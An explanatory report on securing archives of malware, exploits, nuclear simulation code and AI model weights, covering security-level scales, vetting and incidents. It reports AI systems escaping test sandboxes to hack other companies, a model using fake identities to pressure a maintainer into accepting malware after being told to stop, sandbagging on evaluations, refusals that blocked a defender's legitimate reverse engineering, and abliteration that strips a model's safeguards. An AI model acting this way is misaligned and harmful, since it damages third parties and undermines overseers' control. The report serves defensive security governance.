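# How archives of dangerous code and AI model weights are secured and governed

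## What dangerous code is and why institutions keep it

A hazardous artifact is any file that could cause serious harm if someone copied it or ran it in the wrong place. Examples include computer viruses, programs that break into phones, software that simulates nuclear reactors, and the trained weights of an advanced AI model. Antivirus laboratories, intelligence agencies, universities, national laboratories and AI companies all hold such files, usually in an archive, meaning a lasting, managed collection. They keep these files deliberately because they need them. An antivirus laboratory, for example, cannot check that its scanner recognises a virus without a copy of that virus, and much the same is true of the other kinds of file.

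### Four kinds of artifact

A malware sample is a stored copy of a malicious program, often still able to run. Under most of the definitions that NIST, the US standards agency, has gathered, a program is malicious if someone wrote it to do unauthorised things that damage the secrecy, correctness or operation of a computer system. Antivirus laboratories collect samples to build and test detection. VirusShare, an invitation-only online collection, offers live samples to security researchers, incident responders, forensic analysts and "the morbidly curious".

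Old malware samples remain somewhat useful. In *Malware Repository Requirements*, a set of slides from the mid-2000s, Vixie and Dagon described running about 6,000 very old samples through an antivirus scanner, which passed about 800 as clean. After they removed the packing, an outer layer of compression or scrambling that hides a program's real instructions, the scanner flagged 42 of those 800, or about one in twenty. Nobody could have found these missed detections without the old files. Vixie and Dagon also wanted a repository to record which antivirus products had recognised each sample and when, so it would document the history of defences as well as attacks.

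An exploit is code that uses a flaw in other software to gain access or control. NIST calls the flaw a vulnerability, a weakness that someone can use on purpose or trigger by accident. If the software's maker does not know of the flaw or has not repaired it, the exploit is a "zero-day". Security testers use exploits to probe defences. Intelligence agencies use them to break into targets' computers, and contractors build them for sale to those agencies. An archive of exploits tends to hold notes on flaws as well as finished code, and the notes are nearly as sensitive. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart studied more than 200 zero-day flaws for the research organisation RAND. They found that a developer who knows of a flaw needs a median of 22 days to build a working exploit, according to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers*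 (2017).

Governments worry about what a user could design with the results of restricted simulation software, though the software does no harm to the computer that runs it. The best-known example, MCNP, follows neutrons and other particles one at a time through a reactor or a radiation shield. Its sole distributor is a centre that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee founded in 1962, according to the centre's paper, *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)* (2024). In a talk of the same name, Valentine (2024) said the centre had over 2,000 packages and more than 15,000 active customers in over 100 countries. RSICC's purpose is to distribute software, and in fiscal year 2024 it distributed 5,027 packages, 1,530 of them to universities. But US rules on nuclear exports cover MCNP, and the centre keeps records partly so that the government can monitor the use of US nuclear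 technology. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *How To Get The MCNP Code* advises non-US citizens to request only the ready-to-run version, because approval for the source code may be delayed.

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, billions of them in a large model. Whoever holds them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. AI companies keep them to sell access to the model and to develop it further. According to RAND (2024), weights deserve more protection than a company's other secrets because training a model costs far more than running a stolen copy, which makes theft attractive. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief with the weights would need only the model's architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal, and computing time, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand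 tokens (a token is a piece of a word). These prices date from 2024.

Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests, and versions without those refusals are a separate hazard. Developers make some of these versions to measure what a model can do. The OpenAI system that broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026 was running with reduced guardrails for a test, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety Since the Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Users make others by removing the refusals from models with published weights, a procedure called abliteration. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at NYU, called the safeguards on published models "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Defenders also have reasons to want fewer refusals. When investigating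 the July break-in, Hugging Face used models with published weights because the guardrails on Anthropic's closed Claude models had blocked its reverse engineering as if it were an attack.

### Two routes of escape

An archive can lose control of an artifact if someone steals or leaks a copy, or if a running program acts outside the environment meant to contain it.

The theft of the CIA's hacking tools is well documented, and it did not require anyone to run them. Wyden (2020), a US senator, released excerpts from the agency's internal inquiry. The CIA's task force judged that in spring 2016 an employee took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data, including tools from a software development network. The agency did not notice for a year, until the publisher WikiLeaks announced that it had the tools. The task force wrote that the CIA might still have been unaware of the theft if the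 thief had worked for a foreign state and published nothing.

A running program did the damage at Hugging Face. OpenAI had given its system a cybersecurity test in what should have been a sandbox, an isolated environment for running risky programs. According to OpenAI, the system used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers. A model can do this while its weights stay on the developer's machines, because only its commands need to travel over the network. Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* dates OpenAI's detection of suspicious activity to 19 July, six days after the attack ended. That is slow, but far quicker than the year the CIA took. An attack is easier to notice than the copying of a file because it disturbs the systems it reaches.

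Protecting dangerous code from theft means restricting who can read or move it. Institutions can give few people access, let users query a model but not download it, limit removable drives, and log who opens each file. These controls matter even when the program isn't running. Protecting against a running program means limiting what it can reach, including network connections, passwords and privileges on other machines. Encryption can make a stolen disk useless, but a processor needs the program in readable form to run it, so encrypting the stored file doesn't limit what the program does once it runs. A sealed test network doesn't stop an analyst from walking out with a drive, and the CIA's development network had no effective controls on removable media. Some programs pose both risks at once because they can copy themselves while running. A worm spreads to new machines this way, and an AI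 model with access to its own weights could in principle send them out.

### Code beside pathogens and fissile material

Governments have long experience with the dangerous pathogens and fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) that laboratories keep. Code is more like pathogens than fissile material, but it isn't very similar to either.

| | Code | Pathogen | Fissile material |
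|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more copy | Almost nothing | Low, for a laboratory that can grow it | No copying; more material needs an enrichment plant or a reactor |
| Size | Kilobytes to terabytes | A vial or less | Kilograms for a weapon |
| Gap on the shelf after theft | None | Often none, since a droplet is enough | A shortfall in the weight |
| Recall after a leak | None once copies spread | Possible for a missing vial, not for an epidemic | Possible if the police find it |
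| Fading of the hazard | Exploits fade as users install repairs; weights have no repair | Fades with immunity and vaccines, though frozen stocks last for decades | Thousands of years or more |

Stealing code by copying it leaves nothing missing, and this has the widest consequences. A plutonium plant can weigh its stock to find a shortage, a practice called material accounting, but a server holds the same files after a theft as before it. The CIA's task force also had no adequate log to consult, so it could only estimate the agency's loss as a range, with the top nearly 190 times the bottom.

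It is less certain how much a file's size protects it. RAND expected the terabytes of a leading AI model to make unauthorised copying easier to spot or prevent. The CIA's experience gives this some support. The task force in Wyden's excerpts believed, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks never obtained the folder of finished tools, partly because several terabytes are hard to export. But that folder was also better protected than the rest, and the task force estimated that as much as 34 terabytes may have been stolen, which would suggest that size was not much of a barrier. Size hinders a thief who must use a slow connection more than one who can carry drives out of the building. Most malware samples and exploits are also small enough to email.

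An owner also cannot recall a leaked file. In 2024, RAND counted one irreversible leak of a leading AI model to date, and arguably two. Exploits spread in the same way. Through 2025, Google tracked Coruna, an iPhone-hacking kit with 23 exploits, from a customer of a surveillance vendor to a suspected Russian espionage group and then to criminals operating from China. Google could not establish how the kit had changed hands. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence* reports that two former employees of the US contractor L3Harris told the news site TechCrunch that the company's hacking division, Trenchant, had built at least part of the kit, but their claim remains unproven.

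An exploit stops working on a user's machine once the software's maker repairs the flaw and the user installs the repair, but this can take years. Ablon and Bogart found that the flaws in their data lasted 6.9 years on average, and The Intercept (2017) reported that about a quarter of the exploits lasted less than 18 months and another quarter a decade or more. Severe flaws were no more likely than minor ones to be repaired quickly. Some of the hazard remains after a repair is released, on machines that nobody updates. Attackers were still using Coruna in December 2025, although it relied mostly on flaws that were years old and did not work on iPhone software newer than a version released in December 2023 (Help Net Security, *Coruna*). A model whose weights have been published, by contrast, keeps whatever abilities it had, and the danger shrinks only as defences around it improve.

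Vixie and Dagon argued that antivirus companies had no good excuse for withholding their samples, because with human viruses disclosure is an obligation and hoarding is unthinkable. The argument is stronger for information than for samples. Doctors must report an outbreak, but they do not have to send live cultures to anyone who asks, and US law restricts who may possess the most dangerous agents. The repository they designed was closer to this stricter practice, since anyone could upload a sample but only known and trusted contributors could download the whole collection.

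### Where failures start

Failures come from outside attackers, insiders, mistakes, or the program itself. Outside attackers range from amateurs with small budgets to well-funded states, according to RAND's summary of its study (2024). RAND defines five security levels, graded by the strongest attacker each should stop. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third level. The claim rests on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

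Stronger perimeter defences do not stop insiders, who already have authorised access. The CIA's thief was an employee. Williams, a former general manager at a US defence contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to stealing trade secrets, including at least eight exploit components that the contractor had meant only for the US government and selected allies. The Department of Justice says the thefts ran from April 2022 to August 2025. A judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison.

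Security can fail through mistakes, without anyone intending harm. At the CIA, users shared administrators' passwords, and most of the sensitive tools were kept in one undivided space. The network had still passed its certification and met every agency requirement of the time, so the requirements were part of the mistake. In 2026 a misconfigured test by the security company Irregular let one of Meta's AI models reach the internet, where it hacked another company.

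People disagree about whether to blame the company or the program for such an episode. The Associated Press noted that industry critics attributed many of the AI incidents of 2026 to lapses by the developers. That explanation fits Meta's case well but OpenAI's less well, because checking the sandbox against a list of known flaws would not have revealed a vulnerability that nobody knew about. In a third case, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities to press a real software maintainer into accepting malware, and it persisted after Anthropic told it that real developers were involved. A better network barrier might have stopped the messages, but the defence also depended on the maintainer's judgement.

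### From intake to destruction

Suppose an incident responder finds an unfamiliar program on a company's server and sends a copy to an archive. Staff there compute its hash, a short fingerprint they use to check whether they already hold the file, and store it in a password-protected zip file. VirusShare prints its password, "infected", on its front page, so the password prevents accidents rather than theft. Someone then judges how dangerous the program is to decide how strictly to guard it, and the archive decides which staff may handle it.

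An outside researcher soon asks to study the sample, and a laboratory in another country asks for a copy. Meanwhile, an analyst runs the program on an isolated machine to see what it does, and the archive monitors outgoing network traffic for copies. Releasing the sample may require a second person's approval, and the archive should log every step.

Years later, the archive has to decide whether to keep the file, destroy it, or tell the software's maker about the flaw it exploits. The CIA left its old data open to users indefinitely, which increased how much a single thief could take. If the archive deletes the file, an inspector needs a log of where every copy went to confirm that it is gone.

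## Sorting code and models into levels of hazard and protection

An archive has to judge how dangerous a new file is before it can decide how strictly to guard it. Most institutions turn that judgement into a number on a scale, but a scale may grade the hazard of the material, the strength of its protection, or the strength of the attacker that the protection should stop. Most of these scales run up to 4 or 5, so they are easy to confuse.

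When an AI company reaches "security level 3", it means only that the company could probably stop a criminal gang from stealing its model. Readers may mistake the number for a sign that the model is moderately dangerous. A worse mistake is to assume that protection suits the material because it has passed an assessment. The CIA's development network had passed its certification before the agency's hacking tools were stolen.

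### Agents and laboratories in biology

Biologists grade microbes by risk group and use a separate scale for laboratories. In the World Health Organization's traditional scheme, Risk Group 1 microbes are unlikely to make people or animals ill. Those in Risk Group 2 cause disease that is rarely a serious hazard, and those in Risk Group 3 cause serious disease that doesn't ordinarily spread from person to person. Risk Group 4 microbes cause serious disease, spread readily and usually have no effective treatment.

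Biosafety levels, BSL-1 to BSL-4, grade the laboratory. A BSL-1 laboratory needs little more than a bench, a sink and good habits. At BSL-2, staff restrict entry and use ventilated cabinets for work that might throw droplets into the air. BSL-3 adds inward airflow, and BSL-4 adds sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply.

A Risk Group 3 agent doesn't automatically need a BSL-3 laboratory, even though the two scales have similar numbers. The biosafety level depends on a risk assessment, which covers what the staff will do with the agent, in what quantity, and whether the work will make it airborne. US guidelines put HIV in Risk Group 3, but hospital laboratories test patients' blood for it at BSL-2. A laboratory that grows the virus in large volumes needs BSL-3.

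Code needs the same intermediate step. A worm is equally hazardous as material whether it is stored in an encrypted file on a disconnected drive or running on a networked machine, but it needs far more containment when it is running. Biosafety levels are a poor guide to preventing theft, however. Suits and air filters stop a virus from escaping by accident, but a dishonest employee could still steal a vial from a laboratory with excellent ones. Separate rules cover theft in laboratories, and a scale for protecting files from theft likewise has to consider who might try to steal them.

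### RAND's five levels

To build its scale for model weights, RAND first described five classes of attack by the people, time and money each involves, then defined each security level, SL1 to SL5, as the protection needed against one class. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions of the attackers. The table sets these beside some of the measures each level adds.

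| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, ordinary commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, a log of all sensitive access, outside security reviews |
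| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but start with access | Central storage, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading states | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, encryption of weights while in use, four layers |
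| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

The levels are cumulative, so an organisation at SL3 also has every protection from SL1 and SL2. The steps between them are uneven. The attacker's assumed budget grows tenfold from SL3 to SL4 and a hundredfold from SL4 to SL5, so a level's number is not a proportional measure of security.

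To decide which measures belong at which level, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. They range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, armed break-ins and military takeover. Experts then scored, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), how likely a single operation by each class of attacker was to succeed with each vector against an average technology company with only basic security. The countermeasure to a vector went into SL1 if amateurs scored above 1, and could be left until SL4 if only states did. Only states scored above 1 on eight of the 38 vectors, and a company that worries only about criminals could reasonably ignore those eight.

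The scores are rough. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND described the results as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a true average. Each score covers a single operation, so an attacker who tries repeatedly has better odds than the score indicates. RAND thought its assessments were more likely to understate the threat than overstate it, because many state operations never become public.

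The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND's wording reflects this doubt. It describes the first four levels as systems that can "likely" stop their attackers, but SL5 as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve with existing technology. SL1 to SL3 are therefore much better supported than SL4 and SL5.

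A single security level also hides gaps in protection. RAND put crime syndicates and insiders together at SL3 because defending against them costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. A company could spend heavily on keeping criminals out and still have little defence against its own staff. Strong defences in one category also don't make up for weak ones in another. If a researcher leaves a spare copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, an attacker can steal it without getting past the defences around the main copy.

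The scale doesn't specify which models need which level. RAND left that decision to developers and governments. It also excluded models whose weights are already public, since guarding one copy of a file is pointless when anyone can download it. A very hazardous model may therefore have no security level.

### Detailed standards for SL3 and SL5

The 2024 study listed about 40 headline measures for SL3 beyond those of the lower levels, but many were too general for an engineer to implement or an auditor to check. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, replaces them with 262 controls adapted from Special Publication 800-53, the NIST catalogue of security controls that US government agencies use. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND rates as highly feasible. RAND designed the controls so that a company could implement them step by step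 within six to 12 months, but companies have had too little time since August to test that target.

A task force at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, has taken over the work on SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft, was published in March. The aim is that by 2028 or 2029, AI companies will be able to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore covers only measures with long lead times, such as shielded buildings and new security features in AI chips, which take years to design. Senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, though they did not necessarily endorse the text.

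The SL5 draft is an overlay on the same NIST catalogue, so it repeats NIST's controls and adds to them. Many NIST controls contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. One requires an organisation to examine data moving between security zones for "unsanctioned information", without specifying what that is. The draft fills the blank with material designed to corrupt or manipulate an AI model, such as poisoned training data. It covers controls in ten families: access control, configuration management, identification and authentication, physical protection, programme management, personnel security, acquisition, supply-chain risk, communications protection, and system integrity. For some controls it adds only guidance and leaves any blanks for each organisation to fill. It places the most sensitive systems in enclaves, which are small, isolated parts of the network with a cap on outgoing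 data.

RAND's 2024 study dealt with theft of model weights. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues also want to stop sabotage and protect research and software that would help a rival build a similar model. Their main use case is a company close to automating its AI research, because a state would have strong reasons to steal that company's models or disrupt its work.

Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect data meant to corrupt a model. They have also put off until a later version any measures aimed specifically at an AI model that tries to copy itself out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the present course, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

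The standard applies to "covered models", and each company decides which of its models are covered. One company could cover every model it trains and another could cover none of its current models, and both would fully comply. The strictest protection scale in the field therefore depends on a separate judgement of hazard.

The draft also grades people by their access to covered models and critical infrastructure, using five sensitivity levels from SenL-1 to SenL-5. Someone with SenL-5 clearance may enter the most protected rooms without an escort, but someone with SenL-4 may not. SenL-5 is easy to confuse with SL5, which describes a facility.

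### Levels for research secrets and biological data

A company's research methods can be as valuable as its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for new techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. RAND uses a separate scale for these insights, ISL1 to ISL5, with the same five attackers and 44 attack vectors.

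The separate scale exists because an insight is harder to confine than a file of weights. A company can keep the weights on a few servers, but a training technique exists in code, in documents and in the heads of everyone who uses it. Some of the most important insights could be explained in a short conversation. Attacks that hardly matter for weights, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder, can therefore reveal an insight. The protections are also more intrusive. ISL4 includes limits on international travel and a duty to report relationships, and ISL5 includes living quarters on site.

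A company can choose different levels for weights and insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights, if the company thinks attackers are more interested in the weights. This can be reasonable, because a thief can use stolen weights at once but needs computing power, data and engineers to use a stolen training method. A rival state might have all of these, though, and could apply the method to every later model.

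The experts who advised on the insight scale disagreed mostly about cost. Those from conventional cybersecurity questioned whether soundproofed and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies thought the rooms were essential for defending against states. The two groups may disagree because they are familiar with different attackers.

Biological data raises a different grading problem, because the data may do no harm until someone trains a model on it. In *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels, BDL-0 to BDL-4. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* describes the scheme in more detail. The scheme sorts types of data by how much they could add to a model's dangerous abilities, such as designing more transmissible variants of a pandemic virus, and sets technical restrictions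 for each level.

The name imitates the biosafety levels, but the structure is different. A BDL number sets both the hazard grade and the protection, whereas biology puts a risk assessment between the two. This is simpler to administer, and it may suit data better than microbes because a dataset's main danger is that someone copies it and trains a model on it, whichever laboratory it comes from. Its weakness is that researchers have to predict what a type of data would contribute to a model that may not exist yet. Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that there is currently no expert-backed guidance on which data is risky, so some developers make their best guess and leave viral data out of training.

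### Developers' capability thresholds

AI companies connect hazard to protection with if-then rules. They promise to apply certain safeguards, including security for the weights, if tests show that a model has passed a capability threshold.

Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels (ASL) in September 2023 and based them loosely on the biosafety levels. Each label originally covered both the model and its safeguards, so "ASL-3" could mean a dangerous model or a well-guarded one. In October 2024 Anthropic separated the two, much as biologists separate risk groups from biosafety levels. It used capability thresholds to describe what a model could do and ASL standards to describe the safeguards needed once a model passed a threshold. A model passed one such threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear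 weapons.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 classes a model as High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could create unprecedented ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. Safeguards during development matter for an archive because someone can steal a model's weights long before its release.

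Google DeepMind's 2025 framework refers directly to RAND's scale. It recommended security roughly equal to SL2 for a model that could help a poorly resourced attacker cause mass casualties, and SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. This order makes more sense if the levels reflect who would steal each model rather than how hazardous the model is. A leading state already has weapons experts, but it would gain a great deal from an automated AI researcher.

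All these companies revise their rules often, and outsiders have found it hard to hold them to those rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic did best with 34%, Cohere worst with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Some companies also measured their risk relative to competitors, so one company's lower standard could justify another's.

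These scores need some caution because Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The standard they used also came from an earlier proposal by Campos, one of the study's authors. But companies can also be compared with existing practice instead of an outside ideal. A company that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so clearer rules were possible with what the industry already knew.

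### Grading three items

An archive might hold an old virus, an exploit for an unpatched flaw, and the weights of a leading AI model. For each item, its staff have to consider what harm a copy could do, who would try to get it, and what protection would stop them.

The virus dates from the 1990s and infects programs for MS-DOS, an operating system that very few computers still run. A copy could do little harm, and nobody would break in to get one because collectors share such viruses freely. SL1 is enough, and the archive mostly has to prevent someone from opening the file by accident. The virus gets this low grade because it has few targets left. Its age alone would not justify the grade, since attackers can exploit flaws years after they are catalogued. RAND describes a ransomware gang that attacked computers between 2015 and 2018 through flaws catalogued in 2010 to 2012, and reportedly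 earned $5.9 million.

The exploit works against OpenSSL, the software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. RAND counted 21 high-severity flaws reported in OpenSSL over nine years, so an archive could plausibly hold such an exploit. Criminals and states would both want it. SL3 would be a sensible minimum, and an intelligence agency that other states target should aim for SL4.

But RAND designed its levels for very large files, and some of the measures would not help protect an exploit. A cap on outgoing data won't stop someone from taking a file of a few kilobytes, and the person who found the flaw can explain it from memory. Because an exploit is in this respect more like an algorithmic insight than like model weights, the archive would do better to borrow from the levels for algorithmic insights, which divide knowledge into compartments so that few people know the whole.

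The exploit's grade should also fall gradually once users can install a patch. The attackers who stole from the password manager LastPass began by exploiting a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, more than two years after its patch came out.

The weights are the hardest to grade. If tests suggest that the model could do most of the work of an AI research team, leading states would have reason to make stealing it a top priority, so it calls for SL5 protection. A company that cannot yet provide SL5 has to accept weaker protection, keep the model out of use until it can, or not train it. If the company had instead published the weights, the hazard would be the same or greater, but no protection level would apply. An archive that recorded only one number for each item could not show both the hazard and the lack of protection.

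### Abilities that tests miss

Developers have to test a new AI model to find out what it can do, whereas a virologist can usually identify a microbe and look up its risk group. A test shows only what the model did on that occasion, and it may miss an ability because the testers didn't find the right instructions or lacked tools that an attacker would give the model. Stelling and colleagues also mention sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability during testing. Because abilities can appear unexpectedly, they recommend a safety margin, so that safeguards take effect before the model reaches the dangerous level. Most of the 12 companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unidentified risks.

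Developers sometimes apply a level without showing that the model needs it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards. It had not established that the model had passed the weapons threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. That July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biological risks without definite evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

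This policy is reasonable because a developer that guards a harmless model too strictly loses money and time but can relax the protections later, while one that guards a dangerous model too loosely may permanently lose control of the weights. The argument is weaker at higher security levels, where the precautions are much more expensive. The experts RAND consulted disagreed most sharply about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would slow research and restrict collaboration.

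Precautionary grading also makes the level less informative. An outsider who sees a model under ASL-3 safeguards can't tell whether tests showed it was dangerous or were inconclusive. "Cannot rule out" is a matter of judgement. One company may say it when the chance of a dangerous ability is 5%, and another only at 40%, so outsiders can't compare their levels unless both publish the figure they use.

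Unlike most exploits, a stored model can become more dangerous with time, so its hazard grade may need to rise even if its weights never change. People keep finding better ways to prompt models and connect them to other software, so a model that passed its tests two years ago may be able to do more today. An archive therefore has to retest its old models periodically, but moving a model to a stricter level will not secure copies the archive has already released.

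## Vetting the people who handle the material

Even in a strictly guarded archive, some staff have to open, copy or run the artifacts. Vetting means checking these people before they get access and, in the better systems, for as long as they have it. The most complete public example is the US rules for select agents, the pathogens and toxins that require federal registration. No equivalent law covers AI companies, so they have to build their own vetting systems without the police and intelligence records that the government can search.

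### Registration and the FBI's check

An institution that wants to keep a select agent must first register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or with APHIS, the Department of Agriculture's animal and plant health service. It appoints a Responsible Official, who has the authority to enforce the rules on site and is accountable to the government for compliance. The official must pass the same check as the scientists.

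Nobody may have access to a select agent or toxin until the health or agriculture department approves them, following a security risk assessment by the Attorney General. The current rule is *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. In practice, the FBI takes the applicant's fingerprints and searches criminal, immigration and terrorism databases.

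Some findings disqualify a person automatically, including a conviction for a crime that carries more than a year in prison, unlawful drug use, commitment to a mental institution, and citizenship of a country that the US lists as a sponsor of terrorism, unless the person is a permanent US resident. The government may also refuse anyone whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power. Applicants can appeal, and approval lasts three years at most.

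An archive of code could most usefully borrow the definition of access. A person has access if they possess an agent or have "the ability to gain possession" of it, so a technician with a freezer key needs approval even if they never open the freezer. For code, it would cover system administrators, the people who run backups, and anyone who knows a shared password. The CIA could not have drawn up an accurate list of people with access, because users there shared administrators' passwords.

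Vetting an existing workforce takes time. In November 2003 the government had to issue provisional approvals because the Attorney General had not finished the first round of assessments, according to the Federal Register's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2005). An AI company that introduces vetting late will likewise have to choose between stopping work and letting unvetted people continue. Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard for SL5 allows provisional access only with extra safeguards.

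### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to US news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Federal rules at the time mostly covered shipments between laboratories, so a laboratory that only kept anthrax did not have to register. Congress passed a new law in 2002. The first regulations under it, the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2002), extended control to possession and use and introduced the checks on individuals.

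In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He died by suicide that July while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the evidence. If the FBI was right, the background checks introduced after the attacks had a serious gap, because Ivins kept working with select agents under the new rules and so must have passed the FBI's own assessment. An expert panel later reviewed his psychiatric records and concluded that his history should have disqualified him, but the Army had never followed it up.

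Many people doubt the FBI's conclusion. It traced the spores genetically to a flask Ivins kept, but other people had access to it. A National Research Council committee reported in 2011 that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. Some of Ivins's colleagues didn't believe he could have prepared the spores unnoticed. The FBI had also spent years pursuing another scientist, Steven Hatfill, before the government cleared him and paid him a settlement. The Army's failure to examine Ivins's records was a weakness in its vetting whether or not he mailed the letters.

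The government responded by adding a second kind of check. A 2010 executive order led to a rule, the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012), that put the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and mass casualties, including anthrax and Ebola, into a group called Tier 1. The institution itself must assess whether people are suitable before they work with a Tier 1 agent, and must keep monitoring them afterwards. The assessment relies on interviews, referees and reports from colleagues, and is meant to find problems that a database search for convictions would miss, such as lies on a CV, worrying behaviour or severe personal pressure.

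When an institution ends someone's access, the Responsible Official must immediately tell CDC or APHIS and give the reasons. If the person also has permission to work at a second laboratory, that laboratory's official must also be told immediately. Withdrawing access to code is harder, because an archive has to cancel passwords, remote connections and access keys saved on laptops, as well as take back badges and change locks. None of these steps affects copies the person has already made.

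### Nuclear work and security clearances

US nuclear programmes monitor health and behaviour more closely. Under the Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program, people who handle nuclear explosives or large amounts of weapons-usable material must be recertified every year. Recertification involves a supervisor's review, a medical and psychological assessment, and random drug tests. A supervisor who has a concern removes the person from the work before investigating. The Department of Defense runs a similar Personnel Reliability Program for people who work with nuclear weapons.

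These programmes depend on colleagues reporting one another, which can fail across a whole unit. In January 2014 the Air Force suspended more than 90 missile launch officers at a base in Montana for cheating in proficiency tests or for knowing about the cheating and not reporting it. Their jobs all required them to be certified as reliable.

Security clearances are more common and less intrusive. The National Industrial Security Program sets the rules for companies that hold classified information under government contracts. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency investigates their employees, then enrols those it clears in continuous vetting, which automatically checks criminal, financial and terrorism databases. This addresses a weakness of the select agent system, where up to three years can pass between assessments. But database checks cannot detect that someone has grown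 resentful or befriended a member of a foreign intelligence service.

The CIA clears all its employees to a high level, and one of them still took its hacking tools, just as Williams took exploit components from a defence contractor. These cases show that an archive shouldn't rely on vetting alone. They don't prove that clearances are useless, because nobody can count the would-be thieves that a clearance process rejected or deterred.

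### What AI companies can do themselves

A company can verify an applicant's identity, education and past jobs, and check criminal records within the limits of state law. Identity is worth checking carefully. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that people "seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it. Anthropic also warned that states or competitors could pressure staff after they join, which a check at hiring cannot catch.

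Limiting each person's access to what their job needs reduces the damage when vetting fails. OpenAI has had trouble with this, according to *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters story published by NDTV. Five people familiar with the company said that most of its code was in one place, so anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The volume of code may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it for them. OpenAI replied that it keeps its model weights and much of its most sensitive work elsewhere, under strict controls.

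In July 2026, three researchers at the security company Hacktron AI broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and from there reached this shared code. More thorough vetting of those employees would have made no difference, because they weren't the intruders. Narrower access could have limited what the intruders saw.

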